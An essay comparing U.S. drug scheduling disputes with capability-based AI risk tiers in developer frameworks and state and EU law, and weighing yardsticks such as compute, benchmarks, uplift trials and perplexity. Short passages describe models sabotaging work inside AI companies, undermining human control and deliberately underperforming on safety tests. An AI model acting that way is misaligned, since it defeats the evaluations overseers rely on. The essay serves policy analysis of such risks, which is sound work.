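# What Drug Scheduling Disputes Teach About Capability-Based AI Risk Tiers

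## How drug schedules and AI capability tiers work

Drug scheduling sorts drugs into ranked legal classes, with tighter controls on the more dangerous ones. In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970 sets out five classes, called schedules. Since 2023, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and, later, several governments have built similar systems for AI. They rank models by the dangerous tasks the models could do, or by a proxy such as the amount of computing used in training, and attach duties to each rank. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers these duties. Models that have crossed the same threshold, and so are subject to the same duties, form a risk tier.

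American officials, doctors, companies and patients have argued over the drug schedules for more than fifty years, in hearings and in court. AI tiers are about three years old and have no comparable record of disputes.

### The five drug schedules

With a few exceptions, the government may not place a drug in a schedule without making three findings about it. They concern its potential for abuse, its accepted medical use, and its safety or the dependence it can cause. The U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) has a different set for each schedule:

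| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Medical use in the United States | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No currently accepted use | No accepted safety for use under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Currently accepted use, in some cases with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe psychological or physical dependence | Fentanyl |
| III | Less than drugs in Schedules I and II | Currently accepted use | Abuse may lead to moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
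| IV | Low relative to Schedule III | Currently accepted use | Abuse may lead to limited dependence relative to Schedule III | Phenobarbital, a sedative |
| V | Low relative to Schedule IV | Currently accepted use | Abuse may lead to limited dependence relative to Schedule IV | Medicines with a little codeine (at most 200 mg per 100 ml) |

The schedules are less regular than they look. Schedules I and II require the same finding on abuse, so the law separates heroin from fentanyl by medical use and safety. From Schedule III down, the Act sets each schedule's level of abuse potential only by comparison with the schedules above it, and there is no unit or scale on which to place a drug. The Act defines neither "potential for abuse" nor "currently accepted medical use", and people have litigated over both. No schedule fits a drug with a modest potential for abuse and no accepted medical use,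 and in practice the government has kept such drugs in Schedule I.

The lists in the statute also don't reliably show a drug's current schedule. Amphetamine still appears there under Schedule III, where Congress put it in 1970, although the government long ago moved it to Schedule II. The current lists are in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Before making the three findings, the Attorney General has to consider eight factors. In plain words they are:

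1. how likely people are to abuse the drug, in itself or compared with other drugs;
2. what scientists know about its effects on the body and mind;
3. the general state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. its history of abuse and the pattern of abuse today;
5. how widespread, lasting and serious that abuse is;
6. the risk to public health;
7. how strongly users come to depend on it, mentally or physically;
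8. whether it is an "immediate precursor", a chemical from which people make a drug that is already under control.

The factors have no assigned weights, and a drug need not reach any particular score. They also rely on different kinds of evidence. Laboratory work can supply much of the evidence for factors 2 and 7, but factors 4 and 5 depend on how people have used the drug, so somebody must already have been using it.

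One department evaluates a drug and another decides its schedule. The health department (HHS), with its drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writes a scientific and medical evaluation and recommends a schedule. The Attorney General has the power to decide, and normally delegates it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police and regulatory agency. Under the U.S. Code, the evaluation binds the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters, and if HHS recommends against controlling a drug at all, the Attorney General may not control it.

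A drug can enter a schedule, or move between schedules, by three routes:

- **Ordinary rulemaking.** The Attorney General, acting on his own initiative, at the request of HHS or on a petition from any interested party, makes a rule on a formal record after offering a hearing.
- **Emergency order.** To avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", the Attorney General may put a drug in Schedule I after 30 days' notice, on factors 4, 5 and 6 alone, for two years and at most one more (temporary scheduling).
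- **Act of Congress.** Congress can place, move or remove a drug by passing a law, without making the findings or following the procedure.

When a treaty obliges the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General issues an order placing it in the schedule he considers most appropriate, without the usual findings or procedure.

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. In May 2024, the Department of Justice proposed moving it to Schedule III through ordinary rulemaking. On April 23, 2026, while that proposal was still pending, the department used a treaty provision of the Controlled Substances Act to move some marijuana immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The order covers marijuana in FDA-approved medicines and marijuana under a state medical license. The department set a new hearing on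 the rest, to begin in late June.

Outside federally approved research, it is a crime to make, dispense or possess a Schedule I drug, and the DEA sets yearly production quotas even for the research supply. Doctors may use drugs in Schedules II to V as medicine, under rules on DEA registration, prescriptions, records, security and labeling. Recreational use is illegal in every schedule, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the penalties for some offenses depend on the drug's schedule.

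### The tiers that AI developers set for themselves

AI companies wrote the first AI tiers as voluntary policies, and legislators later borrowed from them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts the company frameworks among the foundations of the California, New York and European laws. All the company frameworks use some version of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. They differ in where they set their thresholds and in how firmly they commit the company to a particular response once a model crosses one.

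**Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023. The policy's best-known term, AI Safety Level (ASL), originally covered both a class of model and the safeguards that class needed. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, the term refers only to levels of protection Anthropic maintains for existing models. For more capable models, the policy lists four thresholds and pairs each with the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

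The first threshold covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second threshold covers new weapons that could cause damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it could replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

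The third threshold concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. It depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily and give it broad access to sensitive assets, and when it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where models help train and test their successors.

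The fourth threshold, automated research, is the hardest to pin down. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The second condition means twice the normal rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily meet this condition, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

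Anthropic's own staff test the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway. Outside review is required only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions.

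When a model crosses a threshold, the company responds partly with safeguards and partly with an argument. For known weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (smaller programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for vetted users, searches for ways around the safeguards, and security controls. Anthropic's (2026) policy page includes an earlier plan for the design, in which slower monitoring after the fact backs up the real-time screening, and staff quickly patch newly found workarounds. For new weapons, the company promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

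Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its case on misalignment with eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists limitations. Anthropic's executives have to judge whether this long chain of reasoning holds, whereas a DEA official placing a drug in a schedule has to make three findings.

In November, Anthropic applied its fourth threshold in a way that has no parallel in a drug schedule. On November 9 it published the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out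 that both statements can be true. The threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, so a forecast can trigger it.

**OpenAI**, the maker of ChatGPT, uses more conventional tiers. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability and sets two ratings in each, High and Critical. Roughly, a High model significantly increases existing dangers, and a Critical model creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. Both ratings concern severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

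| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
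| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

An area gets onto this list only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to harm, the ability must be measurable, and the damage must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with earlier tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies other abilities, such as long-range autonomy and deliberately underperforming on tests, but does not rate them.

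OpenAI tests its own models. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. A High rating means that OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release and adequate security during development, except that a High rating for self-improvement brings only the security requirement. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development too, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard.

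OpenAI gave its first Critical rating on September 1, 2026. Its *Path to Astra* rates the Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and describes the stronger safeguards that the rating requires. OpenAI was already revising the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

**Google DeepMind** calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines these as the points at which a model, without countermeasures, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Some levels cover the misuse of models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to help with cyberattacks, or to manipulate people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. Others cover models that could accelerate or automate AI research. The framework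 also covers, in a more exploratory way, models that might undermine human control.

Google DeepMind runs the tests itself. It uses early-warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level, because abilities can improve between rounds of testing. Reaching a level leads to stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and a review of the safety case before outside release. For the levels on AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

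### The tiers that governments set

The **European Union's AI Act** has a single upper class for general-purpose AI models, those "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵.

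The company counts the compute itself and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's size, abilities and number of users. A company with a model in the class must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The testing must include attacking the model as an adversary would.

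The American state laws classify companies as well as models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

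**New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also combines compute and revenue thresholds. Developers above the same $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). **Illinois's SB 315** is similar and takes effect the same day. It is also the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

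Compute and revenue appeal to legislators largely because they are easy to count and hard to dispute, but neither measures danger. A large company can have a harmless model, and a cheaper model can be more dangerous than an expensive one. The state laws therefore specify who must have a framework, while each developer defines the dangerous levels and decides whether its model has reached them. As a result, the companies' voluntary policies now serve some legal purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

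### Why scheduling is the closer comparison

Drugs and AI models are both dual-use, meaning that the property that makes them valuable also makes them dangerous. Fentanyl relieves severe pain and kills people who take too much of it. A model that can find security flaws helps both the people who repair software and those who break into it. In both fields, somebody assigns a ranked label that carries legal or voluntary duties. But the European class has only one level, and AI companies, unlike drug makers, mostly assign the labels themselves. A drug's schedule also takes its medical use into account, whereas an AI rating of High or Critical reflects only danger.

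Most writers who draw lessons for AI from drug law have focused on drug approval, not scheduling. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) is an early example, and Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell took up the idea for frontier models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Approval is a yes-or-no decision about a particular product. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must show the FDA that the medicine is safe and effective for a stated use. Scheduling assigns a substance to one of several ranked levels of control, and it doesn't require an applicant. The government can schedule a street drug that no company has submitted for approval, and heroin is in Schedule I with no manufacturer to argue for it.

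A single medicine can go through both FDA approval and scheduling. When a company applies for approval of a drug that acts on the central nervous system and appears open to abuse, the U.S. Code requires HHS to pass that information to the Attorney General. If HHS then recommends control in Schedules II to V, the Attorney General has 90 days from the approval or the recommendation, whichever comes later, to issue an interim rule. The FDA's approval makes the drug available to doctors, and the schedule sets the conditions under which they prescribe it and pharmacists stock it.

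Marijuana shows that a drug's legal status can differ between federal statutes. State-licensed medical marijuana has been in Schedule III since April 2026, so a dispensary registered with the DEA may be able to comply with the CSA. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has not approved marijuana itself as a medicine, and shipping an unapproved drug across state lines remains unlawful under a different statute.

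The AI tiers mostly resemble drug scheduling rather than drug approval. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply, not whether the model works well or whether the world is better off with it. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to approval, because the company must explain in them whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. However, Anthropic's own executives act as both applicant and approver.

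## Measuring the potential for harm

The Government Accountability Office pointed out again in 2026 that the Controlled Substances Act leaves "potential for abuse" undefined. Congress had already used the phrase in the Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965, which covered stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens. That law had no ranked classes, so a drug's potential for abuse determined only whether it came under control.

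### A yes-or-no test that became a ranking

In January 1966 the head of the FDA, who administered the 1965 law, issued a regulation with four ways to show a potential for abuse. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, follows them from that regulation into present practice. In plain words they are:

1. People take the drug in amounts that endanger their own health or the safety of others.
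2. Significant amounts leak out of legitimate channels, such as manufacturers and pharmacies. Regulators call this diversion.
3. People take the drug on their own initiative, without advice from a licensed practitioner.
4. The drug is new, and it acts so much like a drug already known to have a potential for abuse that the same problems are likely.

Any one of these four routes was enough, but the courts also required the government to show a substantial potential for diversion, unsupervised use or danger. Isolated or occasional nonmedical use was not sufficient. In 1970 a House committee copied the four routes word for word into its report on the bill that became the CSA, and the DEA has relied on them ever since.

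But the new Act has four levels of abuse potential, so it required more than a yes or a no. None of the four routes to a finding of abuse potential specifies a quantity. A drug meets the test of endangering health whether it endangers a few thousand people or millions. An official who knows only that people take a drug without a doctor's advice can't tell whether it belongs in Schedule II or Schedule V.

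Five years after the Act passed, the DEA's former assistant chief counsel, the main author of its regulations, published a list of questions that Congress had left open. They included whether damage to an organ is worse than damage to the mind, whether slow physical decline is worse than acute poisoning, and whether a truck driver who takes stimulants to stay awake counts for less than a teenager who takes drugs at the weekend. Kreit finds that the DEA has never tried to answer such questions and has never described what separates one level from the next. In a 2011 decision on carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant, the agency said that no single test could fully characterize a drug's abuse potential.

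The courts haven't supplied an answer either. In *Grinspoon v. DEA*, a 1987 case about MDMA (ecstasy), the challenger argued that the DEA had put the drug in Schedule I without stating any standard for a "high" potential for abuse. The First Circuit agreed that the rule stated no standard, but upheld the finding on abuse because MDMA closely resembled drugs such as MDA that were already in Schedules I and II. Resemblance may be a sensible reason to control a new drug, but it is a weaker basis for ranking drugs, because any mistake about the older drug carries over to the newer one.

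Kreit's main complaint is that this leaves the DEA free to put great weight on one kind of evidence for one drug and ignore the same kind for another.

### Marijuana by count and by rate

The DEA refused petitions to reschedule marijuana in 2001, 2011 and 2016. Each time, it inferred a high potential for abuse from the large number of regular users, the widespread use and the vast illicit supply. The 2016 refusal also cited emergency department visits. In 2011, 455,668 visits involved marijuana, compared with 258,482 for heroin and 159,840 for stimulants such as amphetamine. The DEA didn't adjust these figures for the number of users, and far more people use marijuana than heroin. HHS had recommended the same conclusion.

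In August 2023 HHS reversed its position on marijuana. Its *Basis for the Recommendation to Reschedule Marijuana into Schedule III* (2023) still goes through the four routes of 1966, but two of them work oddly for marijuana. The FDA has never approved a medicine made from the plant itself, so outside research there is no legitimate supply to divert, and officials can hardly show diversion. For the same reason, almost everyone who uses marijuana does so without medical advice that federal law recognizes, so the drug nearly automatically meets the test of use on one's own initiative. Both results follow from marijuana's legal status and reveal little about the drug itself.

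The main change was in what HHS counted. Its 2023 discussion of danger to health opens with the same sentence as the 2016 refusal, which states that some people take marijuana in hazardous amounts. The 2016 text followed this by noting that a large number of people use the drug, whereas HHS wrote in 2023 that the vast majority of users come to no dangerous outcome. HHS then calculated what it calls utilization-adjusted rates by dividing the number of bad events linked to a drug by the number of people who reported in a national survey that they had used it in the past year.

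| Drug (schedule in 2023) | Emergency visits, 2021 | Emergency visits per 100,000 users | Poison center abuse cases per million users, 2019 | Hospital stays for poisoning per 100,000 users, 2020 | Overdose deaths per 100,000 users, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin (I) | 506,355 | 46,281 | 7,201 | 757 | 22.22 |
| Cocaine (II) | 342,770 | 7,119 | 389 | 145 | 4.79 |
| Benzodiazepines (IV) | no figure | no figure | 139 | 73 | 0.14 |
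| Marijuana (I) | 804,285 | 1,529 | 70 | 11 | 0.04 |
| Alcohol (none) | 2,996,516 | 1,715 | 41 | 4 | 0.08 |

The hospital stays and deaths in the table each involved only one drug. Marijuana still accounts for more emergency visits than heroin, but heroin's rate per user is about thirty times higher. Heroin's rate of overdose deaths per user is more than five hundred times higher.

Marijuana compares less favorably on some of HHS's other measures. About 30% of people who used it only nonmedically met the criteria for a use disorder (the current medical term for addiction and milder problems), the same share as for cocaine, although severe cases were more common among cocaine users (12% against 5%). The share was 81% for heroin and 17% for alcohol. Marijuana had 70 poison center cases per million users, slightly more than oxycodone's 61 and far more than hydrocodone's 13, and both of those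 opioids are in Schedule II. HHS's general conclusion that marijuana does less harm than the drugs in Schedules I and II therefore has strong support from the data on deaths and hospital stays, but weaker support from the data on dependence and calls to poison centers.

HHS cautioned that its comparisons are descriptive. Users of different drugs differ in age and health, and doctors may look harder for some outcomes than for others. The denominators come from a national survey that doesn't reach people in prison or people sleeping on the street. The survey probably misses many heroin users, which would make heroin's rates look higher than they are. Opponents of rescheduling also objected to the choice of comparison drugs, because heroin was the only other Schedule I drug on the list and drugs such as LSD were left out.

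Even if one accepts the rates, they don't determine which schedule a drug belongs in. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives in Schedule IV, did worse than marijuana on every measure in the table for which HHS had figures. Scheduling by those rates would put marijuana in Schedule IV or V. HHS recommended Schedule III, and conceded that its rankings of harm often don't match the comparison drugs' schedules. Kreit suspects that the deciding factor was the sheer number of marijuana users, which HHS had earlier set aside.

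### Three rules for ranking the same drugs

The dispute is easier to see with small numbers. All the figures below are invented.

| | Users | Serious outcomes per user | Total serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Drug B | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| AI model C | 500 million | 1 in 5 million | 100 |
| AI model D | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

An official who counts users will rank drug A as the greater problem, because it has fifty times as many, while one who looks at severity per user will pick drug B, which is a hundred times as dangerous to the person taking it. Drug B also causes twice as much total harm, but if drug A had more than 100 million users, it would cause more total harm than B without any change in either drug's chemistry.

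Now suppose that model C is a general chatbot and model D is a specialist biology model open to a few research groups. Model C has far more users, but each user of model D is 5,000 times as likely as a user of model C to cause a serious outcome. This time the model with more users also causes more total harm, with 100 incidents for model C and 20 for model D.

A doctor deciding what to prescribe needs to know the rate of harm per user, while a health minister with a fixed budget probably cares more about the total harm. The number of users measures only exposure, and it seems a poor basis for judging danger unless someone multiplies it by the rate of harm.

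AI adds two complications. Serious outcomes vary in severity, and a single incident with model D could in principle kill more people than all 100 incidents with model C. The number of users can also change overnight. If a thief copied model D's weights and put them online, and two million people used the model at the same rate of harm, the total would rise from 20 to 2,000, even though the model's capabilities hadn't changed.

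The companies' capability thresholds are closest to a measure of severity per user, since they describe how much more one person or a small team could do with a model's help. The revenue thresholds in the state laws are closer to a count of users.

### Scoring drugs on sixteen criteria

The best-known attempt to replace such arguments with explicit scores came from Britain. In 2009 the government dismissed David Nutt, a psychiatrist, as chair of its advisory council on drugs after he publicly criticized how it classified them. He set up an independent committee, and in 2010 he, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published a ranking, *Drug harms in the UK*, in *The Lancet*.

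At a one-day workshop, members of the committee and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria concern harm to the user, such as death, dependence and the loss of relationships, and the other seven concern harm to others, including injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost. On each criterion, the group gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the others in proportion, with 0 meaning no harm.

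A score of 100 for crime isn't worth the same as a score of 100 for death, so the group also had to weight the criteria. They used a method called swing weighting. For each pair of criteria, the participants asked how much the step from no harm to the worst drug's harm mattered on one compared with the other. A drug's overall score is then the weighted average of its 16 scores:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆, where the weights w add up to 1.

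Alcohol scored highest with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. The scores had almost no correlation with the drugs' classes in British law (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match).

Alcohol's place at the top depends heavily on the weight given to harm to others, which accounts for 46 of its 72 points. The other 26 are for harm to drinkers. Crack cocaine has 37 points for harm to users, heroin 34 and methamphetamine 32, so someone who cared only about harm to users would rank all three above alcohol. How much harm to others should count is a question of values that experiments can't settle. But the method makes its weights explicit, so anyone who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the ranking.

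In a 2011 paper in *Addiction*, *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson argued against ranking drugs by harm. One of their objections is that a single score mixes the harm a drug does to a typical user with the harm it does to the whole country, which depends on how many people use it. They also pointed out that people often take drugs in combination, so harm can't always be attributed to one drug.

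Their deeper objection is that scheduling decisions should depend on how much harm would change if a drug's schedule changed, which a ranking of present harm doesn't measure. Heroin users suffer partly because heroin is illegal, expensive and of unknown strength, while alcohol does much of its damage because it is legal and cheap. In the same year, Stephen Rolles and Fiona Measham made the related criticism that such rankings don't separate the harm of a drug from the harm of the policy toward it.

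In his reply, *Let not the best be the enemy of the good*, Nutt argued that the existing classes already ranked drugs by harm, and did it badly, so an imperfect ranking with visible reasoning would be an improvement. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall similarly argued that the scales could be improved, but that policy based on limited science was better than policy based on none. In 2015 a panel of experts from across the European Union used the same method and arrived at nearly the same order. This shows that experts can repeat the exercise, but not that their weights are right, and it doesn't address the objection about policy.

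Both sides seem to me partly right. A scored ranking describes harm better than a bare finding of "high" potential, but it is not enough to choose a schedule. The AI companies have avoided part of the problem by not combining ratings for different risks. OpenAI rates biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement separately, so it does not have to decide how many points of cyber risk equal a point of biological risk.

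### Four yardsticks for AI models

Officials scheduling a drug can usually wait for evidence from people who use it. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no such evidence and must rely on some measurement taken beforehand.

**Training compute** is the simplest of these, and the European Union bases its threshold of 10²⁵ operations on it. Companies can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts. But in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

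A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for gains in efficiency. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. The threshold also doesn't account for gains made after training, such as those from giving a model more processing time for each question. A company that wants to stay below the threshold can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, unless the rule also counts the compute that went into the large one.

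Drug potency is a rough parallel to AI capability. HHS cites measurements showing that the average content of THC, the main intoxicating compound in marijuana, rose from 8.9% of samples' content in 2008 to 17.1% in 2017. Potency is easy to measure and plainly matters, but HHS still had to look at outcomes to find out how much harm the stronger product did.

**Benchmark scores** are closer to what people worry about because they show which of a fixed set of tasks a model can do. Developers often use them to set an upper limit on risk. If a model fails at the easier parts of a dangerous job, it presumably can't do the whole job. This reasoning stops working once models pass the tests, and developers are close to that point, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. One remedy the essay raises is to test models on problems that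 nobody has solved yet, as the mathematics projects FrontierMath and First Proof do. A model can't have memorized the answers to such problems, but its skill at open problems in mathematics is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Developers have an incentive to get low scores on safety tests, and the easiest way to get one is not to try very hard. Laboratory work on THC shows how much a result can depend on effort. For decades researchers couldn't get animals to dose themselves with THC consistently, which would normally suggest a low potential for abuse. They succeeded after developing new training procedures, and HHS concluded that the earlier failures reflected the methods and didn't invalidate the later results. A model's failure on a dangerous task may also reflect the test methods, or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

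**Uplift trials** measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers then compare the two groups' success rates. Anthropic drew on such a trial when it tightened its safeguards in 2025.

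These trials are probably the best match for the companies' thresholds, but they are slow and expensive, and small ones are hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of 20 people succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 25%, but if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. A simulation also leaves out much of a real attack, including the months that a determined group could spend on it.

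A trial's designers can change its result without falsifying anything. If the comparison group is allowed to use search engines and older AI models, the new model will seem to add less. Novices who get an hour of practice with the model will do worse than novices who get a week.

**Perplexity** is the newest proposal. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens:

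log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss when they measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well, comes later.

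In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on November 22 that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He argues that new abilities, including ones nobody has written a test for, come mainly from better prediction of text. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

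On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea of limits further by calling for labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

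OpenAI's figures suggest that much would depend on the exact number. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the 13 models for which OpenAI had published results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the old rate, models would have taken about eleven months to go from a log-perplexity of 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate they would take about seven weeks, which would leave little time to reach agreement.

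On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for them. He also stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab can improve a model at that stage without changing its loss.

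Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, offers some evidence on how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially since a cap would give labs a new reason to improve models in other ways.

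Comparing labs is also hard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two hypothetical models each have a total surprisal of 1,000 units on the same passage. One splits it into 1,400 tokens and scores 0.71 per token, while the other splits it into 2,000 and scores 0.50, so the second appears to be far past Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the choice of test text would still be a problem. OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code, which other labs can't use unless OpenAI shares it, and a lab that had the sample could train on similar material.

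Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it registers gains in efficiency. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it for that reason, and Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems right. Low perplexity, like high compute, is a reason to test a model thoroughly, but it doesn't show whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

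### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

All four measures describe only the model, so they don't give the probability that someone will be harmed. That also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well the safeguards work. In the hypothetical example, Model D became a hundred times as harmful when its weights leaked, but its test scores would all have stayed the same.

Koessler and colleagues therefore distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per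 flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The case for risk thresholds is that they concern what people care about. A company that has set an acceptable level of risk in advance will find it harder to justify a higher one to itself later. It can also spend its safety budget where the risk is greatest, and switch to a better safeguard if one becomes available.

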